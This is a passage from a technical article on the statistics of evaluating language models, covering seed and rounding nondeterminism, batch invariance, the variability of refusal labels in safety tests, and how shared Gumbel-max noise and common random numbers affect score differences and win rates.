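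Comparing a gain with the range of single runs is sensible when the gain rests on one run, but too strict when it rests on averages of ten. The standard errors in the table make sampling luck an unlikely explanation for the AIME'24 gains of STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR, but they cover only generation noise on those 30 problems. On the 30 problems of AIME'25, DeepScaleR kept almost all of its gain and STILL-3 lost most of its own. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting, meaning that training had suited the models to the older problems. Prompt noise could also contribute, because a method that helps more on some problems than others will show different gains on any two sets of 30.

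The experiment varied only the sampling seeds and tested one released model for each of seven training methods, so it can't show how much a second training run would have differed. These methods change a model's weights, so the experiment also provides no evidence for or against best-of-N or reward-guided decoding, which leave the weights unchanged.

The lesson about noise carries over to inference-time methods, because a method's score on 30 problems is also an average of 30 partly random outcomes. The number of runs needed may differ. In the earlier example of a prompt with a 30% success rate, best-of-8 with a perfect checker had about a quarter of the generation variance of a single answer. On such prompts, it would need about a quarter as many runs for the same precision, though each run would require generating eight answers per problem. A few pilot runs of the actual method are a better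 guide than a fixed rule of ten runs.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, but rounding can still change its output when numbers are added in a different order. Yuan and colleagues give an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the BF16 format, which can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and the total rounds down to 1 again after adding 0.0027.

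Servers group requests into batches for efficiency, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still produce a different result for the same request in another batch. Batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of other users. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post that identifies this as the main reason online models give varying answers.

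A rounding difference changes the text only where the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer has many such places. Yuan and colleagues compared the greedy answers that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to MATH500 problems across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The answers diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems with BF16 and on 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic.

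Runs can produce different text and still give the same result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes between identical text, stable outcomes on each task and stable overall statistics. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated greedy runs on a fixed set of prompts. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical between runs, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Those changes mostly cancelled out, and the harm gap, a summary measure, moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight runs.

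Under random sampling, changing the hardware seems to act much like changing the seed. Yuan and colleagues averaged the reasoning model's AIME'24 score over 16 sampled runs on each of six hardware and batch configurations. With BF16, the standard deviation of these averages was 1.7 points, and it fell to 0.4 when each average covered 64 runs. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run for the same model, so random sampling alone would give about 1.6 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.8 for averages of 64. The standard deviations with 32-bit precision were also similar, at 1.2 and 0.7 points. Rounding prevents exact reproduction, but its effect seems to average out over repeated runs.

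Other differences between systems can shift the average itself. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found AIME'24 differences of up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. If each average covers ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. The 8-point gap is therefore hard to attribute to sampling alone, though it was the largest of several they examined.

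Verma cites a study by Pape and colleagues (2026) that changed only the engine, the program that runs the model. Across five engines, one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points, and the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from the engines' default settings and some from rounding.

Settings can change scores far more than seeds do. In one of Verma's own tests, a model scored 93.18% on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 output tokens and 0.08% with a limit of eight. The eight-token score might be very reproducible, but it is almost useless as a measure of the model's ability. Running more seeds won't correct for a difference in settings, so two methods should run with the same hardware, software and length limit unless the difference is part of a method.

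### The cost of exact reproduction

Using 32-bit arithmetic removes most of these differences but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of answers then diverge, and memory use is 34% lower than with full 32-bit precision.

Another solution is batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026) defines a calculation as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch or on its position among them. The widely used engines vLLM and SGLang both offer this. However, according to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs it can slow down the whole batch and reduce throughput by 56%.

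Newer systems achieve batch invariance with much less slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubles it. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast calculation routines are already batch-invariant, and that batch invariance is lost when engines switch between routines as the batch changes. Holding constant the few values that control this choice results in 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' deterministic modes.

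Exact reproduction helps with debugging and with checking published results, but it doesn't make a run more representative. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a deterministic system picks the same one every time, and the score still depends on that choice.

### Refusals that change between seeds

Safety tests often record one response to each harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examined how much that response depends on chance. Four models each answered 876 harmful requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Because that figure mixes the effects of seed and temperature, the next table holds the temperature fixed and gives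 the percentage of requests whose label changed across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The changes at temperature zero can't come from the seed. Some probably come from rounding, since Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. Others come from the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1. Of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature zero, at least nine had five identical responses, so the judge alone caused the changes on those requests.

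Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the share of requests that changed, averaged over all 20 settings, from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were the least stable category, perhaps because the models' training leaves it unclear whether to refuse them.

The share of requests whose outcome changes between runs depends on the number of runs, so it does not measure the noise in an average refusal rate. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that five runs will include both compliance and refusal, and a 64% chance that 20 runs will. The generation variance on that request is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in both cases.

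*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data. Qwen 2.5 7B responded to 313 harmful prompts without a safety instruction. Going from five to 25 responses per prompt barely changed the share of responses that failed (5.9% to 6.2%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 36 to 57.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that testing each prompt only once or a few times underestimates the risk of failure. This is true of the risk that a prompt will produce a harmful response at least once, which matters when users can retry. But one response per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, which is usually what a comparison of two methods needs.

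Larsen suggests labeling each request from one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the majority includes the response being compared.

An average over many requests can be precise even when individual labels change with the seed. If a quarter of the 876 requests had an even chance of refusal or compliance and the rest always got the same label, the refusal rate would have a generation error of √(0.25 × 0.25 / 876), or 0.8 points. With 50 requests, it would be 3.5 points.

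### Win rates under repeated sampling

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the random seed affects a win rate. SHARD is a training method that teaches a model to give safe but more helpful answers to sensitive questions. The researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model with several training seeds, so they kept each trained model fixed and varied the sampling seed. Two models answered the same 50 prompts five times at temperature 0.3, and a judge compared each answer with one fixed answer from the original model.

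| Model | Average win rate for helpfulness | Standard deviation across seeds | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 3.9 points | 85.7% and 95.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.7% | 3.1 points | 66.0% and 75.5% |

Sampling noise of 3 or 4 points is too small to explain win rates this far above 50%. It would matter more when comparing two inference-time methods that differ by only a few points. Both methods would normally produce new answers and add noise, whereas here the original model's answers stayed fixed and added none.

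The test also leaves out prompt noise. A win rate of 70.7% on 50 independently chosen prompts has a total standard error of about 6.4 points, roughly twice the variation that Phi-4 showed across seeds. Manoranjan and colleagues also point out that the test doesn't replace retraining with several seeds. A second training run might produce a model with a different expected win rate, which resampling the first model can't detect.

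### Reducing variation from shared choices

Scores also depend on choices such as which worked examples appear in the prompt. Experimenters usually fix these for the whole test, so an unlucky choice affects every question, and adding more questions doesn't reduce its effect. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) make new random choices for each question, run the experiment several times and average the scores. The effects on different questions are then independent and partly cancel out. They report about the same stability as earlier methods with less than half the computation.

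Sampling seeds can cause a similar problem. If a program restarts its random number generator with the same seed for every prompt, every answer begins with the same draw, and the effect of that draw may not average out over the test. Giving each prompt and each repeat its own recorded seed keeps the draws separate and still lets the experimenter reproduce the run.

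## Giving two methods the same random numbers

The common random numbers technique gives two systems the same random draws, so that luck tends to affect both scores and partly cancels from the difference. In the central equation, Var(A − B) = P + G(A) + G(B) − 2C, it changes only C, the generation covariance. Each method keeps its own distribution of outputs, so the true difference Δ stays the same.

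### Common random numbers in simulation studies

Simulation researchers used the technique long before anyone applied it to language models. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, call it the simplest and probably the most widely used way to make comparisons of simulated systems more efficient. Suppose a bank wants to know how much a faster clerk would shorten its queue. If it simulates each clerk with separate random arrival and service times, the faster clerk may happen to face a busier morning. Sharing the draws makes the same customers arrive at the same moments in both simulations.

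The benefit depends on monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity means that both outputs respond to each random number in the same direction. For example, a draw that lengthens one customer's service can only lengthen the waits in both simulations. The covariance then can't be negative, and Glasserman and Yao prove that no other way of linking the corresponding draws would make it higher. Continuity means that similar systems produce similar outputs from the same draws. As the two clerks' speeds converge, the variance of the difference between their queues approaches zero, whereas with separate draws even identical clerks would have different queues.

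Each random number should also have the same purpose in both simulations. If it sets the third customer's service time in one, it should set that service time in the other, not an arrival time. This is easy with inversion, which turns each random number into exactly one simulated quantity. It is harder with acceptance-rejection, which keeps drawing until a value passes a test and so uses an unpredictable number of draws. Glasserman and Yao's main practical advice is to examine what happens when events occur in a different order in the two systems.

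If the covariance is negative, sharing draws makes the comparison noisier. Wright and Ramsay's 1979 paper, *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, describes a typical inventory model in which shared draws produced negative correlation and raised the variance. This could happen if, for example, a surge in demand suited a policy of holding large stocks and hurt a policy of holding small ones.

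### A prompt with two possible answers

Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token. Method A gives the right answer with probability 0.60 and method B with probability 0.65. Their generation variances are 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. With independent draws, the variance of the difference is the sum of these, 0.4675.

Suppose both methods now use the same random number u between 0 and 1, and each gives the right answer when u is below its success rate. Both are right when u is below 0.60 and wrong when it is above 0.65. They differ only when u is between 0.60 and 0.65, so the variance of the difference is 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475. The central equation gives the same result. The covariance is the probability that both are right minus the product of the success rates, 0.60 − 0.39 = 0.21, so the variance is 0.4675 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.0475.

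The result depends on how each method uses u. If B instead gives the right answer when u is above 0.35, its success rate is still 0.65, but both methods are right only when u is between 0.35 and 0.60. The table shows all three designs, with the standard error for a test of 500 such prompts.

| Design | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 | 0.4675 | 3.1 points |
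| Shared draw, same direction | 0.21 | 0.0475 | 1.0 points |
| Shared draw, opposite directions | −0.14 | 0.7475 | 3.9 points |

Independent draws would need almost ten times as many prompts to match the precision of a well-matched shared draw. A program that sorts tokens by probability before drawing could accidentally do the opposite and pair one method's right answers with the other's wrong ones, because the sorted lists begin with different answers when one method favours the right answer and the other the wrong one.

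### Drawing tokens from shared noise

A vocabulary of many thousands of tokens allows more ways to turn random numbers into a choice. Inverse-transform sampling lays the token probabilities end to end and picks the token whose interval contains a single random draw. To couple two methods, the experimenter gives both the same draw and lists the tokens in the same order. The weakness is that changing one token's probability moves the boundaries of every token after it.

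The Gumbel-max rule avoids this by giving each token its own noise:

1. For every token i in the vocabulary, draw a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), which follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Choose the token with the largest value of ln pᵢ + gᵢ.

This picks each token with exactly its probability pᵢ. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) uses an equivalent form that makes the reason clearer, choosing the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. These values behave like waiting times for independent events with rates pᵢ, and the chance that a given event happens first is its share of the total rate.

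To couple two methods, the experimenter uses the same noise values for both but keeps each method's own probabilities. The table shows the toy customer-service model at two temperatures with one set of noise values.

| Next token | Noise | Total at T = 1 | Total at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.59 |
| escalate case | 1.1 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| ask to clarify | −0.3 | −2.25 | −1.84 |
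| deny request | 0.5 | −3.45 | −2.04 |

With this noise, the model samples "look up order" at T = 1 and "escalate case" at T = 2. But most noise values give the same token at both temperatures, as the next table shows.

| Design | Chance of the same token at T = 1 and T = 2 |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 37% |
| Shared draw, inverse-transform sampling | 63% |
| Shared noise, Gumbel-max rule | 80% |
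| Highest possible | 82% |

The highest possible agreement is 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities). Here D is 0.184. Only a procedure that uses both distributions at once can guarantee this maximum for every pair of distributions. The Gumbel-max rule comes close and lets the two methods run separately, which is far more convenient in an experiment.

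The advantage of Gumbel-max sampling over inverse-transform sampling is a property that Oberst and Sontag (2019) named counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. If the noise picks token i under the first distribution, the same noise can pick another token j under the second only if j's probability has grown by a larger factor than i's. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the probability of "look up order" is multiplied by 0.71 and that of "escalate case" by 1.26. Noise that picks "escalate case" at T = 1 therefore can't pick "look up order" at T = 2, because "escalate case" already had the higher total and its lead has grown.

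Inverse-transform sampling lacks this property. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which change to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A draw of 0.4 gives the second outcome before the change and the third after it, even though the third has become less likely and the second is as likely as before. If the fourth outcome were listed before the third, the same draw would give the fourth after the change.

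Oberst and Sontag wanted to know what would have happened to individual patients under a different treatment policy. For that purpose the choice of coupling is a serious problem, because it affects the answer and no data can show which coupling is correct. A comparison of average scores doesn't have this problem. Every valid coupling gives the same Δ, and a poor choice only costs precision. (Win rates, however, can depend on the coupling.)

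In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) compared the two rules on real text. They generated answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each answer, and had the model rewrite everything after it. With both rules, the new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew new noise. The Gumbel-max rule kept it closer than the other rule did.

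### When shared noise lowers the variance of a score

Agreement between tokens is useful only if it makes the scores vary together. Corvelo Benz and colleagues state three propositions about this. Proposition 1 is the familiar result that sharing draws lowers the variance by 2C.

Proposition 2 covers prompts with two possible one-token answers. If both models give each answer a nonzero probability, any counterfactually stable rule lowers the variance. Proposition 3 allows a larger vocabulary with one correct token. In that case, the Gumbel-max rule lowers the variance when the two models' probabilities are close enough, but the proposition doesn't specify how close.

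Monotonicity leads to a broader conclusion for one-token answers. Raising the correct token's noise can only help either model, and raising any other token's noise can only hurt. Both scores therefore respond to every noise value in the same direction, so C can't be negative, however different the models are. Daliri and colleagues' formula for the chance that both models pick a given token also gives a minimum. With success rates p and q, both are right with probability at least

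pq / (p + q − pq)

For rates of 0.60 and 0.65, this is 0.453, so C is at least 0.06. The maximum is 0.21, as in the two-answer case. Between these limits, C depends on the wrong answers and is lowest when the two models favour entirely different ones.

Longer answers don't have this protection. Suppose two methods each begin a solution with algebra half the time and with trial and error half the time. Method A succeeds only with algebra, and method B only with trial and error. If shared noise makes them choose the same approach, exactly one of them succeeds every time. The variance of the difference is then 1, compared with 0.5 for independent draws. This is an extreme case, but in general an early token can commit both methods to an approach that suits only one of them.

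### Results on MMLU and other benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, along with three quantized versions of the largest, which store its weights in fewer bits. Each model answered with a single letter at a temperature of 0.7, and they ran each question ten times with different seeds. They treated the gap in accuracy from 1,000 samples as the true gap and measured how far estimates from smaller subsets differed from it.

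With shared noise, comparing the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models on college computer science questions took 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 3.4 percentage points. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models. The required sample size is proportional to the variance, so at a fixed sample size, a 40% reduction corresponds to a standard error about 23% smaller, and a 75% reduction corresponds to one half as large.

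Not all pairs had reductions this large. Among eight Qwen models, sharing noise reduced the required sample size by at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on MMLU's college computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. Pairs of very different models had almost uncorrelated scores and barely benefited. They are also likely to have a large P, which shared noise can't reduce. Some pairs of Llama models on GSM8K and HumanEval had zero or slightly negative covariance, but their variance was about the same as with independent draws.

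The tests mostly favoured coupling because their answers were short, with one letter on MMLU and a single number on GSM8K. One-token answers don't require sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that with two possible tokens, a researcher can calculate the expected difference exactly from their probabilities, and the same approach works with four letters. MMLU therefore demonstrates the technique clearly, but researchers have most reason to use it when comparisons need many tokens per answer.

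### Applying it to decoding methods

Two decoding methods on one model are natural candidates for shared noise. They have the same vocabulary and start from the same raw scores, so their token probabilities may differ less than those of two separate models. The experiments above compared models, so the benefit for decoding methods is inferred from the mathematics and the results for similar models.

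Truncation works especially well with the Gumbel-max rule because the truncated method picks the same token as ordinary sampling unless truncation has removed that token. Rescaling the surviving probabilities adds the same constant to each ln pᵢ, which leaves their order unchanged. In the toy model at T = 1, top-p with p = 0.8 keeps 83.9% of the probability, so the two methods agree on 83.9% of draws, the highest rate possible.

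For reward-guided decoding with random sampling, the weighted reward simply joins the total:

ln pᵢ + w · rᵢ + gᵢ

In the noise table at T = 1, "look up order" leads "escalate case" by 0.25. The choice between them would change if the weighted reward favored "escalate case" by more than 0.25. With shared noise, the reward changes a token only where its weighted advantage exceeds such a lead.

Sharing random numbers doesn't reduce variance when comparing a sampled method with greedy decoding or with the version of ARGS that always keeps the highest-scoring token, because neither of those makes random draws.

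### How coupling decays over a long answer

Even a small difference in probabilities can eventually make two texts diverge. Daliri and colleagues prove that, under the Gumbel-max rule with shared random numbers, two distributions at total variation distance D produce the same token with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). The chance of disagreement is therefore at most 2D/(1 + D), and no way of coupling the two draws can reduce it below D.

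Suppose that D is 0.01 at every step for as long as the texts match. The chance of disagreement at each step is then between 1% and 1.98%. The noise is new at each position, so the chances of agreement multiply. The probability that the texts still match after 100 tokens is at least

(0.99 / 1.01)¹⁰⁰ = 0.135

and at most

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

The true value is often near the top of this range. Daliri and colleagues measured how often the Gumbel-max rule produced the same next token from two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the rate was often nearly the best possible. When truncated sampling is compared with ordinary sampling, the rule reaches the best possible rate exactly.

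Over 1,000 tokens, the probability that the texts are identical is below 0.01%. For that probability to be between 14% and 37% at the same length, D would have to be about 0.001. As a rough rule, texts are likely to stay identical only if D times the number of tokens is well below one, which is hard to meet with reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

As a simple model, suppose two methods have the same success rate and the same generation variance G, and their texts match with probability s. Suppose also that their scores are the same when the texts match and unrelated otherwise. Then C = sG, and the generation part of the variance falls from 2G to 2G(1 − s). With s between 0.135 and 0.366, the reduction is 14% to 37%, far less than the 90% in the two-answer example.

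Real texts don't follow this model exactly. Two solutions that share their first 60 tokens may continue with the same reasoning in different words, which would raise C. The disagreements are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since some changes barely affect what follows. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a short story about a ship's captain, then changed details in its first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. Deleting the word "trusty" left the rest of the story identical until its closing words. Changing the captain's name from Lyra to Maeve preserved the next sentence and the start of the one after, but led to a different ending.

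Once the texts differ, the same noise affects them differently because it acts on different probabilities. If one text has an extra word, the noise at every later position also falls on a different part of the sentence. A similar mismatch occurs in a queue simulation when events change order.

A small pilot can show whether any useful covariance remains. For each prompt, the experimenter runs both methods several times, with new shared noise for each repeat, and calculates the covariance of their scores across repeats. Averaging these covariances over prompts gives an estimate of C. The experimenter can also use the same runs to estimate what independent draws would have given, by pairing A's first repeat with B's second so that the paired runs don't share noise.

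### Why the same seed can fail

Corvelo Benz and colleagues say that coupling can be implemented efficiently by running both models with the same seed. PyTorch's default sampler already uses a form of the Gumbel-max rule, so this can work if the program sets the seed anew before each answer and both models use the random draws in the same order. Several things in a typical test program can break this match.

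The methods may use different numbers of draws. Suppose one random number generator serves the whole test, and method A answers the first prompt in 80 tokens while method B takes 95. If each token uses one set of noise, A starts the second prompt with set 81 and B with set 96, and their draws no longer correspond from then on. Chatzi and colleagues give a similar warning about their own task, where the same seed isn't enough if the two inputs contain different numbers of tokens. An additional random choice, such as soft best-of-N's final selection, can cause the same shift.

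Batching can also give the two methods different random numbers. If one generator supplies noise to the whole batch, the noise each answer gets depends on its position in the batch, and the assignment changes when a short answer finishes early and another prompt takes its slot. The noise also stops matching when the methods generate different numbers of candidates. If A generates four candidates per prompt and B generates eight, B's fifth candidate gets the noise that A uses for its next prompt.

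Some systems save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them. In the standard version, replacing the small model can change the text even with a fixed seed. Daliri and colleagues solved this by giving both models the same Gumbel noise. In their tests, a large Gemma model wrote the same text whichever of two smaller models assisted it.

### Noise keyed to each token

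A more reliable design calculates each noise value from a key that identifies where the value belongs:

u = h(experiment seed, prompt, repeat, candidate, position, token)

Here h is a function that always returns the same number for the same inputs, but its outputs for different inputs look random and unrelated. The program converts u to Gumbel noise and applies the usual rule. For example, at prompt 12, repeat 3, candidate 1 and position 40, both methods get the same noise for every token in the vocabulary, whatever they generated earlier.

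This fixes each of the failures above. Answer length no longer matters, because the second prompt's noise doesn't depend on how many draws the first one used. Batch order isn't part of the key, so it has no effect. When one method generates four candidates and the other eight, the first four share noise and the rest have their own. Including the prompt and repeat numbers in the key keeps the noise independent between prompts and between repeats. The key must not include the method's name, or the two methods would receive different noise. Any other random choice, such as a tie-break, needs a separate label so that it doesn't reuse a token's noise.

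Keyed noise doesn't require much storage. Saving every value for a 1,000-token answer would mean storing 128 million numbers with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the random number generator's state at each position, which takes only a few integers, and regenerate the noise from it. Their design is close to keyed noise, but it replays a stored state instead of calculating one from a label. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that generates altered versions of student writing by recording the noise values themselves and replaying them on the changed model input.

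An experimenter can couple two methods even if one method's answers already exist and nobody saved the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes an algorithm that draws noise consistent with an observed text. The experimenter could use it to infer noise for stored baseline answers, then run only the new method with the same noise. This requires the baseline's token probabilities at every step, which the experimenter can recalculate from the text if the model and settings are still available.

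The experimenter can first check the setup by running one method twice, with a different prompt order and batch size the second time. The answers should be identical except where rounding changes which of two nearly equal totals is larger. More frequent differences would suggest that the setup is assigning noise to the wrong tokens.

### Access to the model

Shared noise requires control over how the system chooses each token. With an open-weight model, researchers can replace the sampler in their own copy. With a closed model, they need the next-token probabilities at every step. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that companies could use coupling in internal tests or share these probabilities with an evaluation platform. A service that returns only finished text is not enough, even if it accepts a seed, because users can't control which random draw goes to which token.

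Comparisons between different models also need a common vocabulary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting the models to work with single characters, but the conversion relies on approximations that might alter their relative performance. Two decoding methods on one model already use the same vocabulary. Selection rules such as best-of-N and majority voting can be applied to the same finished candidates, so comparing them doesn't require access to the sampler.

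## Win rates under shared and independent random numbers

Sharing random numbers between two methods does not change the true difference between their average scores, but it can change how often one method beats the other. Each average depends only on that method's own distribution of outputs, while the win rate also depends on how the two methods' outputs are paired.

Suppose methods A and B each solve a problem half the time. With independent draws, A alone succeeds in a quarter of the comparisons, B alone succeeds in another quarter, and they tie in the rest. If shared draws make them succeed and fail together, they tie every time, even though each still succeeds half the time.

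### How covariance turns wins into ties

Corvelo Benz and colleagues count a win only when one output is strictly better, so a tie earns nothing. Their Proposition 4 relates this strict win rate under shared draws to the one under independent draws. For pass-or-fail scores, the relation takes one line. If a and b are the two success rates on a prompt and c is the covariance of the scores there, then

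P(A succeeds and B fails) = a − P(both succeed) = a − (ab + c) = a(1 − b) − c

With independent draws, c is zero. Averaged over prompts, sharing draws lowers the strict win rates of both A and B by C, the generation covariance in the central equation, and raises the tie rate by 2C. The difference between the two win rates stays at a − b, so sharing draws doesn't change which of two models is ahead. With three or more models, each pair has its own covariance, so sharing draws can change the order of their average win rates.

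### A ranking that reverses

Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common types of prompt. Model 1 succeeds on 40% of the first type and 100% of the second, model 2 on 48% and 90%, and model 3 on 50% and 89%. Under shared draws, the stronger model on a prompt succeeds whenever the weaker one does.

With independent draws, model 1 beats model 2 with probability 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 on the first type and 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.100 on the second, which averages 0.154. With shared draws, its win probability is the amount by which its success rate exceeds model 2's, which is zero on the first type, where its rate is lower, and 0.10 on the second, for an average of 0.05. The same steps give the win rates for the other pairs.

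| Pair | Wins and losses, independent draws | Wins and losses, shared draws | Wins minus losses, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 0.1540 and 0.1440 | 0.050 and 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 0.1550 and 0.1500 | 0.055 and 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 0.1695 and 0.1745 | 0.005 and 0.010 | −0.005 |

Averaging each model's win rates against the other two gives the rankings.

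| Model | Mean success rate | Average win rate, independent draws | Average win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.15450 (third) | 0.0525 (first) |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.15675 (second) | 0.0225 (third) |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.16225 (first) | 0.0300 (second) |

Model 1 has the highest success rate but ranks last with independent draws because chance does not affect its answers to the second type of prompt. Models 2 and 3 both occasionally fail on these prompts, at different times, so each sometimes beats the other by chance. Chance losses offset these wins, but a strict win rate does not count losses.

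Counting a tie as half a win removes the problem. For pass-or-fail scores, the win rate is then 0.5 plus half the difference in success rates, which does not depend on C. The three averages become 0.50375, 0.49625 and 0.5 whether the random numbers are shared or independent, in the same order as the success rates.

The shared-draw ranking matches the success rates in this example, but it doesn't always. Suppose a specialist always solves the first type of prompt and never the second, while two identical models each solve 60% of both types. With shared draws, the specialist has the highest strict win rate, 0.20 against 0.15, despite its lower mean success rate of 0.50 against 0.60. This happens because the identical models always tie, so neither gets a strict win over the other. With independent draws, they average 0.27 and correctly rank above the specialist. Strict win rates can therefore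 mislead under either design.

### Answers with more than two grades

Counting a tie as half a win guarantees the same expected win rate under shared and independent random numbers only when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose methods A and B each write a poor, fair or good answer with equal probability. With independent draws, each has a win rate of 50%. But shared random numbers could pair A's fair answers with B's poor ones, A's good with B's fair, and A's poor with B's good. A would then win two thirds of the time, although both methods produce the same mix of answers.

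Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that count which of two patients fared better. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) describes a population in which a treatment slightly helps most patients, while the rest have the best outcomes of anyone without it and the worst with it. If the majority is 60%, the treatment helps 60% of patients, but a random treated patient beats a random untreated one only 36% of the time. The opposite can also happen. In an example from *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), comparing unrelated patients gives odds of 1.86 to 1 in favour of a treatment, but comparing each patient's outcome with and without it gives the treatment a win probability of 31%. Statisticians call such reversals Hand's paradox, and according to *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024), even methodological papers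 often confuse the two quantities.

Tests of language models avoid part of this problem because both methods answer the same prompts. Responses to a given prompt still vary with the random numbers used to sample them, and coupling changes how the two methods' responses vary together.

### Six Llama models on chat prompts

Corvelo Benz and colleagues looked for the effect in open-ended chat. The six Llama models from their MMLU test answered 500 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote for the model answer they prefer. The researchers used ten seeds, and GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers and could declare a tie.

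Sharing random numbers produced more ties, with increases of 24%, 11% and 15% in the highlighted comparisons. It also changed the top of the ranking, where the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version tied for first place with independent draws but not with shared draws.

One possible explanation is that sharing random numbers changed the true gap in wins minus losses, because chat answers have many grades of quality. Another is that sharing left the gap unchanged but made the estimate more precise, because replacing wins and losses with ties lowers the variance. For models 1 and 2 in the worked example, the standard error on 500 prompts would fall from 2.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Without an outside measure of quality on these prompts, the experiment can't show which ranking is better.

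### Which win rate to believe

Independent draws match how people use chatbots. Someone who asks a question gets one random answer, and a rival system's answer would come from unrelated draws. The independent win rate is the chance that A's answer would beat B's. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a win rate against a reference model is the only measure that rests on preference data alone and respects how often a model produces each output. Independent draws suit such a measure because the result depends only on each method's distribution of answers to each prompt. With shared draws, it also depends on the coupling, so the Gumbel-max rule and inverse-transform sampling could give different win rates for the same two methods.

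In medicine, Even and Josse take a similar position. They would ideally compare each patient's outcome with and without treatment, but nobody can observe both, so they propose comparing independent patients with the same characteristics. This corresponds to comparing independent answers to the same prompt.

The argument for shared draws is that an experiment meant to measure the effect of changing the system should keep chance the same for both systems. Corvelo Benz and colleagues illustrate this with two identical copies of a model, which an evaluation should treat as equal.

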